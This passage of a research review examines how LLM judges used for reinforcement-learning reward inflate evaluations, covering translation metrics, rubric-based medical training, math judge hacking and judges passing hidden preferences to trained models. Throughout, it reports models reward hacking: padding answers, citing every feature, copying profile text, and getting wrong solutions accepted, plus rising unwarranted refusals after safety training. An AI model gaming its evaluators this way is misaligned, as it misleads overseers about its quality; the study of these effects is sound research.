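The judge with unrelated errors measures the true gain in the third row only because it applies the intended standard. If it followed the same mistaken rules as the training judge, it would measure a gain of 1.25, twice the true gain. Separate judges therefore do not protect against a mistake in the rules they share.

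A more accurate judge raises the true gain and reduces how much luck inflates the reported one. If both judges have error variance W and true quality has variance V, the reported gain is 1 + cW/V times the true one, so sharing a very accurate judge does little harm. However, a developer can't identify the more accurate judge by checking which one reports the larger gain when used for both training and evaluation. In the table, the noisier judge reports a gain of 2.50 and the more accurate one reports 1.97, even though the noisier judge chose the worse answer. Measuring each gain in the judge's own standard deviations doesn't help either, because both gains are then 1.77.

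This example assumes normal distributions, errors unrelated to quality, and a single round of selection. Under those assumptions true quality never falls, whereas over-optimisation can lower it, so the example probably understates the danger of a shared judge. It also treats c as fixed, but two judges might make unrelated mistakes on ordinary answers and the same mistake on the unusual answers that training produces.

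### Metric interference in machine translation

The effect of using one judge for both training and evaluation is easier to see in translation, where researchers have many automatic metrics and, for some texts, human scores of the same translations. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "metric interference" for tuning a system with one metric and then evaluating it with the same or a related metric.

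They first looked at a mild case, in which they used a metric only to choose the training data. They trained Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on 80,000 examples chosen from a pool of ten million, either at random or with one of three metrics. The table gives the results from English to Chinese; for MetricX, lower is better.

| Source of training data | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
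| Random choice | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 |
| CometKiwi | 73.0 | 73.2 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET | 68.5 | 74.8 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 72.1 | 73.8 | 2.44 |

Each of the three metrics gives its best score to the model trained on data it picked. All three also score every filtered model above the random one, as do most of the other metrics in the study, so filtering probably helped. But a developer couldn't use these metrics to decide which filter was best.

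Using the same metric to pick translations and to score them can inflate the score. In one test of minimum Bayes risk decoding, a translation model wrote 20 candidates for each sentence, and a metric picked one by comparing each candidate with the others. When COMET, a widely used neural metric, picked the English-to-Chinese translations, their COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, but their score on chrF, which counts character sequences shared with a human translation, fell from 43.2 to 39.8. chrF is too crude to prove that the translations got worse, but Pombal and colleagues found a similar distortion when they compared COMET with human scores of translations from a larger system.

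The usual precaution, evaluating with a different metric, worked poorly here. When BLEURT, another neural metric, was used to pick the translations, COMET scores for individual sentences were again higher than the chrF scores would suggest, though by somewhat less than when COMET was used. The average scores of the two neural metrics still disagreed from English to Chinese, which might have warned a developer, but they agreed in the other three language directions.

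Language models that act as judges had the same problem. When Prometheus 2, an open judge model, picked the Chinese-to-English translations, its own average score for them rose from 3.54 to 4.06. The score from a second judge model, InstructScore, rose slightly, from −6.07 to −5.99. But the translation metrics COMET and chrF both fell, COMET from 81.6 to 80.8. A developer who checked Prometheus 2 only with InstructScore would have seen the gain weakly confirmed, although the translation metrics contradicted it.

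The agreement between two metrics on ordinary text isn't enough to determine how much error they share. COMET and BLEURT scores for individual translations have a correlation of 0.75. In the worked example, two judges with a shared-error correlation of 0.5 would also have scores that correlate at 0.75, and so would two more accurate judges with an error variance of one third and no shared errors. Only the first pair would inflate a reported gain, by half. Distinguishing the two cases requires a comparison with human scores.

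As a remedy, Pombal and colleagues propose MintAdjust, which corrects a metric's score for a system that was tuned with that metric. It is trained to predict the metric's score from the scores of many other metrics, using translations by systems that the metric never influenced. For the tuned system, this prediction replaces the metric's actual score. The method needs no human labels. On human-judged translations from 2024, it ranked systems and individual translations more accurately than leading metrics for most language pairs. It also beat the combined score that the organisers of that year's translation competition used.

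The worked example suggests why the method uses many metrics. Predicting R from a single judge with unrelated errors would put the gain at 0.62, half the true value of 1.25, because a noisy predictor pulls every estimate towards the average. Using nine such judges would raise the estimate to 1.12, and adding more would bring it closer to 1.25. But if the other judges share the training judge's errors, the prediction will contain those errors too.

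### Inflation after reinforcement learning

Liu, Liu and colleagues measured the gap in a reinforcement learning system at LinkedIn and called it trainer-evaluator inflation (*Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation*, 2026). They trained a small Qwen model to turn a member's profile into a short job-search query that leaves out employers, dates and other personal details. During training, Qwen3-8B graded the queries against a rubric. For evaluation, Llama-3.3-70B graded them against a rubric with one more criterion. The table shows each run's gain over the starting model, on a scale from −1 to 1.

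| Training method | Training judge | Independent judge |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a rule against copying | +0.27 | +0.11 |
| REINFORCE++ | +0.24 | +0.11 |
| RLOO | +0.24 | +0.09 |
| PPO | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| GRPO without the rule | +0.09 | −0.04 |

Before rounding, the best run gained 0.265 according to the training judge and 0.111 according to the independent judge, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the training judge overstated the improvement by a factor of 2.4. The last row is more troubling because GRPO without the rule improved the queries according to the training judge but made them slightly worse according to the independent one. That loss of 0.036 is only just outside the 0.03 margin the researchers counted as a tie.

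The factor of 2.4 does not isolate the effect of using one judge twice, because the judges also differed in model family, size and rubric, and the independent judge graded only 1,000 of the roughly 50,000 test profiles. The independent judge was also more lenient from the start, giving the starting model 0.595 against the training judge's 0.282, which left less room for improvement. If both scales end at 1, training closed 37 per cent of the remaining distance according to the training judge and 27 per cent according to the independent one. By that measure the inflation factor is about 1.35, though this figure also reflects the other differences between the judges.

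The two judges ranked the five trained models in almost the same order. A developer who knew that training helped and only wanted to pick the best run would have chosen the same model with either judge. But the training judge was misleading about whether a weak method had helped at all.

An earlier version of the project shows the opposite kind of failure. Its rubric did not penalise copying, and the model learned to paste long pieces of the profile into the query, which grew to an average of 106 characters instead of 14 to 18. Under the newer rubric, Qwen3-8B scored these queries at −0.815, and the independent Llama judge scored them at −0.646. A judge from the family that supplied the reward could detect the copying once the rubric covered it, so in this case the developer needed a better rubric more than a different judge.

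### A smaller effect in safety training

Safety training can produce much less inflation than this. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to withstand attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns. Before each reply, the model assesses the user's intent and writes a decision such as "comply" or "refuse". The paper compared two rewards. One came from a rule that checked whether the written decision was right for the conversation, which was already known to be harmful or benign. The other came from HarmBench-13B, a classifier that read the final reply.

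GPT-5-mini supplied the main safety scores, and five more judges scored the same models. Ma and colleagues describe all five as held out from training, but one of them, HarmBench-13B, was the training judge for the classifier-trained model. It was new to the rule-trained model, so the experiment unintentionally tests whether training on a judge inflates that judge's scores. The table gives the classifier-trained model's safety rate minus the rule-trained model's, in percentage points, averaged over five benchmarks.

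| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | +2.5 | −5.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +3.0 | −4.5 |
| StrongREJECT | +3.6 | −4.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | +2.0 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3Guard | +0.7 | −7.9 |
| HarmBench-13B | +2.8 | −2.5 |

If the classifier-trained models had learned to exploit HarmBench-13B, they would score unusually well in the last row. They score slightly better there than their average across the other five judges, by 0.5 points for Llama and 2.3 points for Qwen3, but each model scores even better with another judge. All six judges also agree on which reward worked better for each model, although it was a different reward for Llama than for Qwen3.

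On Qwen3-8B, the model trained with the classifier reward gains 44 points over the untrained model when scored by HarmBench-13B, and between 29 and 42 when scored by the other judges. Most of the excess comes from how HarmBench-13B scores all the models, since the rule-trained model also gains 47 points under it. Without the rule-trained model, the comparison would have been misleading, because the excess would have looked like inflation specific to the classifier-trained model.

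The effect may be small because refusing is an easy way to get a high reward on this task. Every judge rates refusals as safe, so the model could score well without exploiting the classifier's particular weaknesses. But the Qwen3 model's rate of unwarranted refusals on XSTest rose from 7.2 per cent to 16.8 per cent with the classifier reward and to 26.4 per cent with the rule. As in the Qwen3Guard experiment, the safety scores alone could not show this increase.

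Another way to reduce shared error is to take the judge out of training, as the rule-based reward does. The rule's mistakes come from a different source because it checks only the written decision. A model could in principle write "refuse" and then help with the request. The judges evaluate only the reply and would have caught this, and the high safety rates suggest that it seldom happened.

### Scoring each model with the judge it was not trained on

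Some researchers design their studies to avoid this problem. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studied agents on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without giving the new dose. Before safety training, a Qwen 2.5 model guessed 1,500 milligrams twice a day and entered it in the record. After safety training, the same model asked for the dose instead.

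Two models, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, rated a large collection of agent records for safety and helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 3. Plaut used DPO to train one set of agents on pairs chosen by Qwen's ratings and another on pairs chosen by GPT-5 mini's, then had the other judge score each set. Both judges were given the same instructions, so training and evaluation used different judges but the same standard.

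Safety training alone, at its stronger setting, raised the average safety score of four models by 0.97 points when Qwen scored them and by 1.12 points when GPT-5 mini did, so the agents had learned behaviour that a second judge also scored as safer. After later training for helpfulness, they kept on average 84 per cent of their safety advantage over agents trained only for helpfulness.

No judge scored an agent it had helped train, which protects the result from inflation but also means the design can't measure that inflation. After training for helpfulness alone, safety scores rose for all four models when GPT-5 mini supplied the training ratings and Qwen did the scoring, but fell for three of the four when the judges swapped roles. Because the swap changed both the training ratings and the scoring judge, either could have caused the difference.

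Scoring both sets of agents with both judges would let the developer estimate the inflation. The developer adds the two scores that the judges give to the agents they trained, subtracts the two they give to each other's agents, and halves the result. Differences in the judges' strictness and the agents' quality cancel, which leaves the inflation. In the worked example with unrelated errors, this gives (2.50 + 2.50 − 1.25 − 1.25) / 2 = 1.25, which is exactly the overstatement. If the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the result is only about 0.62. The remaining 0.62 of overstatement is in all four scores, so comparing the two judges cannot reveal it.

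Human assessment can find errors that two judges share. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes some human assessment in its work on agents that practise caring for people with dementia. The agent, a nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, talks to a simulated patient. Part of its reward comes from a rule that tracks the patient's distress and resistance from turn to turn. A much larger Qwen3.5 model judges the whole conversation and flags serious safety violations, such as endorsing something dangerous. A flagged conversation loses all credit for good care and receives a fixed penalty.

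All the main results come from a separate evaluation judge, Claude Opus 4.7, which is from a different model family than both the agent and the training judge. It found violations in 22.4 per cent of the untrained agent's conversations and 2.1 per cent of the fully trained agent's. When the agent was trained with the full method except the penalty for flagged conversations, the rate was 6.8 per cent. The comparison between 6.8 and 2.1 per cent is the most useful one here, because it shows that using the training judge's safety verdicts in training also reduced the violations found by a judge from another family. Six caregivers and four other experts compared conversations in pairs and consistently preferred the trained agent's, though they assessed the quality of care and did not count violations.

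Song and colleagues give no scores from the training judge in their main comparison, so the size of any inflation is again unknown. Their judges are more independent than the rest of the set-up. The largest improvement over the next-best method, from 0.71 to 0.83, was on a rubric about how the patient's mood and cooperation develop. The turn-by-turn reward measures something close to this in the simulator. If the simulated patient calms down too easily in response to certain phrases, the agent will learn those phrases, and any judge that reads the conversation will see a calmer patient.

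### Traits that pass through a judge's scores

Besides misreporting what training did, a judge can change the model in ways that its instructions don't describe. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave judges a liking for a particular animal, through either instructions or fine-tuning. The models being trained had one to two billion parameters and wrote only lists of invented words or numbers. They were trained with GRPO, and the reward was the log probability that the judge assigned to each list. They never saw the animal's name or any text written by the judge.

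To isolate the trait, the researchers paired each run with another that differed only in the judge's favourite animal, then measured how far the two trained models' own preferences had moved apart. Of 46 usable combinations of model, judge, type of list and pair of animals, 18 showed a shift, always towards the judge's preference, though one of these narrowly missed the stricter statistical threshold. The shifts were small. They changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by 2 to 18 per cent and seldom altered which animal a model named when asked. In two of the combinations, the researchers removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed, and the shift disappeared.

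The judges in these experiments were versions of the same model as the trained one. With a judge from the other family, none of the 46 combinations showed a reliable shift. The other judges' preferences still showed in their scores, but on different lists, and those lists did not move the trained model in the same direction. The same was true of larger, eight-billion-parameter judges, including those from the trained model's own family. Family is thus only a rough guide to whether a trait will pass. The outcome depended on whether the judge's scores lined up with the way this particular model changes during training.

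Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers. In seven of twelve combinations, the trained model's preferences shifted at some point in training, and in four of those the shift also appeared in its answers. Six shifts were still present at the end, two of them against the judge's preference. The models were small, and a probability is a much finer signal than the handful of grades that most safety judges return, so the effect with a typical safety reward could be weaker. The finding is still relevant when a model judges its own answers. If the same judge also supplies the evaluation score, it may fail to mark down a manner that it favors.

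### When sharing is reasonable, and when another family is enough

Developers have good reason to use the training judge in some evaluations. Training then directly optimises the score they want to improve, and people need to check only one judge against their own verdicts. Debugging is also easier, because a score that fails to rise on new prompts suggests a problem with the optimisation or overfitting. If the training judge's score rises while an independent judge's stays flat, as nearly happened with PPO in the job-search study, the reward itself is suspect. A developer needs both scores to tell these cases apart, so the training judge remains useful for diagnosis even when its score shouldn't determine a release.

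Most of these advantages come from sharing the rules, not the scoring model. Plaut kept the instructions fixed and changed the judge, so a disagreement has fewer possible explanations than in the job-search study, where the rubric also changed. In the worked example, sharing a judge doesn't make the chosen answer worse, whereas a training standard that is only half right halves the true gain. Sharing harms the model later, when the developer trusts an inflated score and so stops looking for faults or chooses the wrong reward for the next round. The next section discusses experiments that change the training judge and show how much the quality of the reward matters in practice.

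Evaluating with a judge from another model family removes the quirks of a single model, and the evidence for this is reasonable. At LinkedIn, an independent judge showed that a training run hadn't helped, and animal preferences did not pass between families. But changing families doesn't remove errors that come from similar training data or from the rules. COMET and BLEURT are separate metrics, yet each distorted the other's scores. In Gehrmann's experiment, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other far more often than either agreed with people. Guard classifiers can share blind spots too. The evaluation judge should also come from a different family than the trained model, because language-model judges tend to favour answers from their own family, as Pombal and colleagues note from earlier work.

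Whether the second judge is independent enough depends on the decision. Suppose the developer of the medicine assistant will release a new version only if its true gain is at least 1, and the gain measured with the second judge is 1.8. With the error variances of the worked example, the true gain would be 1.2 if the shared-error correlation were 0.5, and 0.9 if it were 1. If the developer can rule out correlations above 0.8, the judge is independent enough for this decision, whatever family it comes from. The same judge would not be independent enough if the measured gain were 1.1, because any correlation above 0.1 would put the true gain below 1.

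To estimate the correlation, the developer can ask people to score a sample of answers, subtract their scores from each judge's, and correlate the two sets of differences. The answers should come from the trained model, not the starting one. Errors in the human scores make the judges look less independent than they are, because each error enters both differences. In the worked example, if the human scores had an error variance of 0.5, two judges with unrelated errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.33. Averaging several raters' scores reduces this bias.

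## Experiments that change the training judge and hold the evaluation fixed

A developer can find out how much the training judge matters by training copies of the same model, with a different judge supplying the reward for each, and scoring them all with the same evaluation. If the prompts, rules and settings also stay fixed, any reliable difference between the final scores comes from the training judge.

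That difference still has two possible explanations. Suppose an evaluation judge gives the medicine assistant 80 points after training with judge A and 70 after training with judge B. Judge A's scores may follow the intended standard more closely than B's do. But A and the evaluation judge may also both give higher scores to long lists of warnings, in which case the extra ten points show that consistency between the judges raises the score, but not that the assistant improved. Scores from one evaluation judge can't distinguish these cases, so the interpretation depends heavily on what the researchers used as their reference.

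### A weak and a strong judge with the same rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open seven-billion-parameter model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. Every question had its own rubric. The training judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the answer met. For each subject, the training judge was GPT-4o-mini in one run and GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model from OpenAI, in another. A panel of three reference judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, applied the same rubrics with the same instructions but never affected the reward.

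With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward rose sharply in both subjects, while the panel's score for the same answers rose much less and then levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the training reward and the panel's score rose together.

To measure the gap, the researchers looked at new credits. A new credit is a criterion that the training judge marks as met at one check but did not mark as met at the previous check, 25 training steps earlier. They defined

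exploitation rate = points for new credits that the whole panel rejects / points for all new credits.

The table gives the rate as a percentage. If the medicine assistant gains credit for three equally weighted criteria and all three panel judges reject one of them, the rate is 33 per cent.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
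|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9 | 39, rising to 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8 | 63, rising to 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1 | 15 to 21, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1 | 19 to 28, no upward trend |

Mahmoud and colleagues call these rates lower bounds, because a credit counts as wrong only if all three panel judges reject it. They conclude that a stronger judge reduces exploitation without eliminating it. However, the rate would be above zero even if the model had learned nothing, because answers and verdicts vary between checks and some mistaken credits appear by chance each time. The rise under GPT-4o-mini is therefore better evidence of exploitation than the level under either judge, and some of the 15 to 28 per cent under GPT-OSS-120B may be ordinary error. When the researchers repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on models of 14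 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

The two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, made similar kinds of mistake. GPT-5.4 and a smaller related model sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause. In 36 per cent of cases the answer met only part of the criterion, in 35 per cent the judge inferred something that the answer did not contain, and in 29 per cent it accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in almost the same proportions. This suggests that replacing one judge with the other would leave the same types of weakness in place, though it doesn't prove that they err on the same answers.

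The damage looked milder on an outside test, HealthBench, which is OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations. Physicians wrote its grading criteria, and here GPT-4.1 applied them. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain, which implies a starting score near 0.23. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as judge finished at 0.316. On this test, training with even the weaker judge was better than no training.

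To find a good stopping point without paying for a panel, Mahmoud and colleagues used the trained model's own probabilities. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers compute

gap = average per token of [log P(answer without the rubric) − log P(answer with the rubric)].

The gap is close to zero if the model would write such answers without seeing the rubric, and negative if it would not. In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. The training reward instead peaked at or near the end of every run. The method assumes that the rubric describes a good answer, so a faulty rubric would produce misleading results.

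The researchers chose the "weak" and "strong" judges by their agreement with the panel that would later evaluate the results. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was therefore both better and closer to the evaluation, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Expert labels help, because they show that the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, is also worse by a human standard. On roughly 3,200 judgements in each subject, GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 on a version of F1, similar to the panel members (79.4 to 81.3), while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. A shared developer is unlikely to explain the difference, since both training judges and one panel member come from OpenAI. But each combination of judge and subject had only one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

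### The same panel without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues then changed the evaluation standard but kept the same panel of evaluation judges. The panel compared answers from the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B against the original model's answers. It preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when it judged overall quality without the rubric.

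On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness, but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics are a likely explanation. In a sample of 500 prompts, about 90 per cent of the rubric points were for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6 per cent depended on whether claims were true or on leaving something out. The trained model's answers became 2.8 times as long. The researchers present the link between the rubrics and these changes as a correlation, because they did not retrain the model with rebalanced rubrics.

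Part of the reversal comes from the panel's new instructions to look for padding and pay special attention to false claims. Someone who wanted exhaustive answers might prefer the rubric, but few people would accept more factual errors in medical advice in exchange for more complete answers.

The training judge and the panel agreed well because both followed the same incomplete rubric, so their agreement hid the rubric's fault. The choice of training judge still mattered under the general assessment. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it fell by 0.95 and 0.31. Neither judge applied the general assessment during training, so a closer match to its instructions can't explain why the stronger judge did less harm. Judge quality helped in its own right, but not enough to make training worthwhile by the general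 assessment.

### Several training judges for medical dialogue

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a larger set of training judges in *InfiMed-ORBIT*, a study of medical conversations. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 2,082 dialogues. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote a rubric for each dialogue after seeing rubrics from similar HealthBench cases. The researchers varied the judge that applied these rubrics in training, but always used GPT-OSS-120B to grade the trained models on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult cases that they had kept out of rubric-writing.

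The table also shows two measures of how well each training judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on a separate set of 200 cases. Cohen's κ compares verdicts on single criteria, and the rank correlation compares scores for whole cases.

| Training judge | κ with GPT-4.1 | Rank correlation with GPT-4.1 | Training steps | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | 7.22 |
| Qwen3-4B, judging itself | 0.235 | 0.391 | 200 | 13.64 |
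| Qwen3-8B | 0.465 | 0.650 | 200 | 14.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.415 | 0.696 | 200 | 17.89 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.585 | 0.806 | 140 | 17.20 |

The model trained with GPT-OSS-20B, which belongs to the same family as the evaluation judge, did slightly worse than the one trained with Qwen3-30B. This suggests that sharing a family with the evaluation judge gives no large advantage, but the GPT-OSS-20B run was 60 steps shorter. In another comparison in the paper, a set-up that appears to match the Qwen3-30B run scored 15.34 after 140 steps. If the set-ups do match, the model trained with GPT-OSS-20B was about 1.9 points ahead after the same number of steps.

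That lead could come from family resemblance or from better judging, because GPT-OSS-20B also agreed more closely with GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 is also an OpenAI model, so using agreement with it to measure a judge's strength may itself favour GPT-OSS-20B. Separating the two explanations would require an unrelated judge of equal strength, measured against physicians and trained for the same number of steps.

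Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger judges consistently train better models. The rank correlations for the four judges fit that conclusion if we ignore the different training lengths. The κ values fit it less well, since Qwen3-8B had a slightly higher κ than Qwen3-30B but trained a model that scored 3.3 points lower. Qwen3-4B, the weakest judge, agreed poorly with GPT-4.1, yet by judging itself it achieved 60 per cent of the gain that Qwen3-30B produced.

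Changing the rubrics affected the score more than switching between Qwen judges. The final score fell from 17.89 to 10.69 when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the rubrics without seeing any examples. A more expensive method that replaced the physicians' examples with ones written by several language models did just as well after 140 steps (15.60 against 15.34). This weakens the argument that the drop supports a shared standard, which relies on the physicians' examples having come from the benchmark's own family of cases. Criteria written without examples were more likely to have a near-copy in another case, but such copies were still rare (1.29 per cent of criteria, against 0.08 per cent), so repetition alone probably doesn't explain the lower score.

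In another comparison, GPT-OSS-120B evaluated both models and gave 17.5 points to the one trained with rubrics it had written and 20.2 to the one trained with DeepSeek-R1's rubrics. Using the same model to write the training rubrics and score the result brought no visible advantage here.

### Judge accuracy and how deeply training exploits it

Math problems have known correct answers, so the evaluation doesn't depend on the evaluator's taste. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (October 2026), Wang trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. The training judge saw the problem and the model's solution but not the correct answer, and the reward reflected the judge's confidence that the solution was right.

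Before training, Wang set a threshold at which the judge accepted 80 per cent of correct solutions, and recorded f₀, the share of wrong solutions it accepted. If the share later rises to f, the depth of hacking is

depth = (f − f₀) / (1 − f₀).

The depth is zero if the judge accepts the same share of wrong solutions as it did at the start, and one if it accepts all of them. For instance, the three-billion-parameter Qwen judge at first accepted 27 per cent of the smaller model's wrong solutions and later accepted 86 per cent, which is a depth of about 0.8.

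Wang compared depth with AUC, the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table covers the smaller model, which solved 33 per cent of the held-out problems before training.

| Training judge | AUC before training | Depth of hacking | Problems solved after 150 steps (%) |
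|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.98 | 9 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 0.99 | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 0.83 | 11 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 0.85 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.67 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.82 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.37 | 33 |

Hacking tended to be deeper when the judge was less accurate. Over all 12 combinations of judge and trained model, depth and AUC had a rank correlation of −0.69, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The interval is probably too narrow because the combinations share judges and models. Judges with similar AUCs also sometimes produced quite different depths. With the larger model, a small Qwen3 judge and a Llama judge both had an AUC of about 0.70, but the depths were 0.98 and 0.80.

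Even the best judge in the table only kept the model from getting worse. Wang therefore repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The share of problems the larger model solved then rose by 5.4 percentage points, while training with the seven-billion-parameter Qwen judge had left it unchanged. The smaller model showed no reliable gain even with the correct answers, so the judges may have had little to do with its lack of progress.

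With 12 combinations, Wang could not formally separate the effect of the judge's accuracy from the effect of its lead over the trained model. But in a pair of runs that Wang had picked in advance, the judge with the larger lead gave way 3.5 times sooner, which counts against the idea that the lead matters more.

Wang also had Llama 3.2 3B re-score wrong solutions that the Qwen judges had accepted, to check whether another judge would accept them too. On the same kind of scale, the depth was 0.05 and −0.18 for solutions from the runs with the smallest Qwen judge, so Llama accepted them only slightly more often than ordinary wrong solutions in one case and less often in the other. For solutions from the runs with the two larger Qwen judges, the depth was between 0.07 and 0.36, although some of those solutions were correct and Wang's software had misread them. A better training judge allows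 less hacking, but these results suggest that the remaining errors may be ones that other judges also miss, since easily noticed errors no longer earn a reward. A second judge would then become less useful as the training judge improved. This is still a conjecture, because only one judge re-scored the solutions.

The experiments used small models, no KL penalty and judges that answered yes or no without reasoning first. Each combination had two to four runs.

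### Errors that matter and errors that do not

An overall accuracy figure treats all mistakes alike. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, November 2026) built a task in which they could introduce one kind of mistake at a time and compute the true reward exactly. A small program allows or blocks a request from an AI agent according to ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and earlier violations. The trained model explains the program's decision by citing features. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a computer can list every minimal set of features that settles a decision. The true reward is high if the explanation cites the features that mattered and leaves out the rest.

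The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps with the exact reward or with one of several degraded judges. The model's true score before training was 0.73. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs.

| Training judge | Its own final score | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Exact, but with one rule missing | 0.62, 0.46 | 0.88, 0.84 |
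| A language model (Claude Haiku) | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.52, 0.35 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Rewards citing what mattered, ignores extras | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Rewards any set of features that settles the decision | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.67, 0.64 |

The judge's own score is almost useless as a guide to the true score. The judge with a missing rule gave the second-lowest scores, after the noisier judge, but the model it trained was about as good as the one trained by the exact judge. It scored explanations too low but mostly ranked them correctly, and GRPO-style training depends on the ranking. The judges in the last two rows did not penalise extra features, so the model learned to cite nearly everything. When a judge checked only the decision, almost every answer earned full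 marks, and 137 of the 150 steps gave the model nothing to learn from.

For this question, then, the relevant kind of agreement is agreement about rankings. Arunkumar and colleagues measured it before training as the selection error s, the probability that a judge prefers the worse of two explanations. They fitted the loss in true score, compared with training on the exact reward, as

loss ≈ b × s × u,

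where u is the share of training steps in which the rewards differed at all. The coefficient b was 1.81 for judges that scored explanations too high on average and 0.77 for judges that scored them too low. With s = 0.2 and u = 0.6, an over-generous judge would cost 0.22 points and an over-strict one 0.09. The researchers' explanation is that an over-generous judge pays the model for a bad habit it can easily adopt, while an over-strict judge mostly fails to pay for good answers.

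They then repeated the work with different software and hardware, and in some runs with a different model. In all ten new runs with the judge in the last row of the table, the model again finished with a lower score than its counterpart trained on exact rewards, and in seven of them the difference exceeded two standard errors. Over-generous judges were again the more harmful kind. But the losses were between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment, and none of the explanations the researchers tested accounts for the smaller losses, so the formula's coefficients cannot be used elsewhere. The finding that a language-model judge did no harm also rests on a single run, on a task with unusually clear answers.

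Another test used real access-control rules that the models had not seen. The model that cited nearly everything got the highest combined score, 0.78 compared with about 0.74 for the models trained on the exact reward, though the intervals overlap. Even with an exact reference, a developer looking only at that score would have had no reason to suspect that training had caused a problem. The problem was visible in the separate figures, since the model cited 97 per cent of what mattered but about 30 per cent of its citations were irrelevant.

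### The model's habits and the judge's mistakes

A judge's mistake affects training only if the model produces an answer that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this into a prediction. For each kind of empty or formulaic answer that a judge might wrongly accept, they computed

exposure = (how often the starting model gives it) × (how often the judge accepts it).

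Exposure multiplied by the number of answers per training step gives the expected number of undeserved rewards per step. Suppose the medicine assistant writes 256 answers per step. If 5 per cent consist only of a stock warning, and the judge wrongly passes 40 per cent of those, stock warnings receive about five undeserved rewards per step. If a bizarre answer appears once in a thousand answers, and the judge wrongly passes it 90 per cent of the time, it receives about one every four steps. The bizarre answer would look like the worse problem in a test of the judge alone, but the model is likely to learn the stock warning first.

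Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics against seven judges, which compared its answers with the correct ones. The model exploited a weakness in the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first weakness it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 and was the model's most frequent habit in only 2. Before 10 further runs, the researchers recorded which weakness they expected the model to exploit first, and they were right in 9.

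However, the researchers had to create the habits by fine-tuning the model to give each kind of answer at a chosen rate before reinforcement learning began. The original model gave such answers only 19 times in about 175,000, and the control runs without added habits showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The experiments therefore explain which weakness a model finds first when it already has the relevant habits, but not how often ordinary models have them. Exposure also did not predict what happened later, because another weakness sometimes took over once the first had spread.

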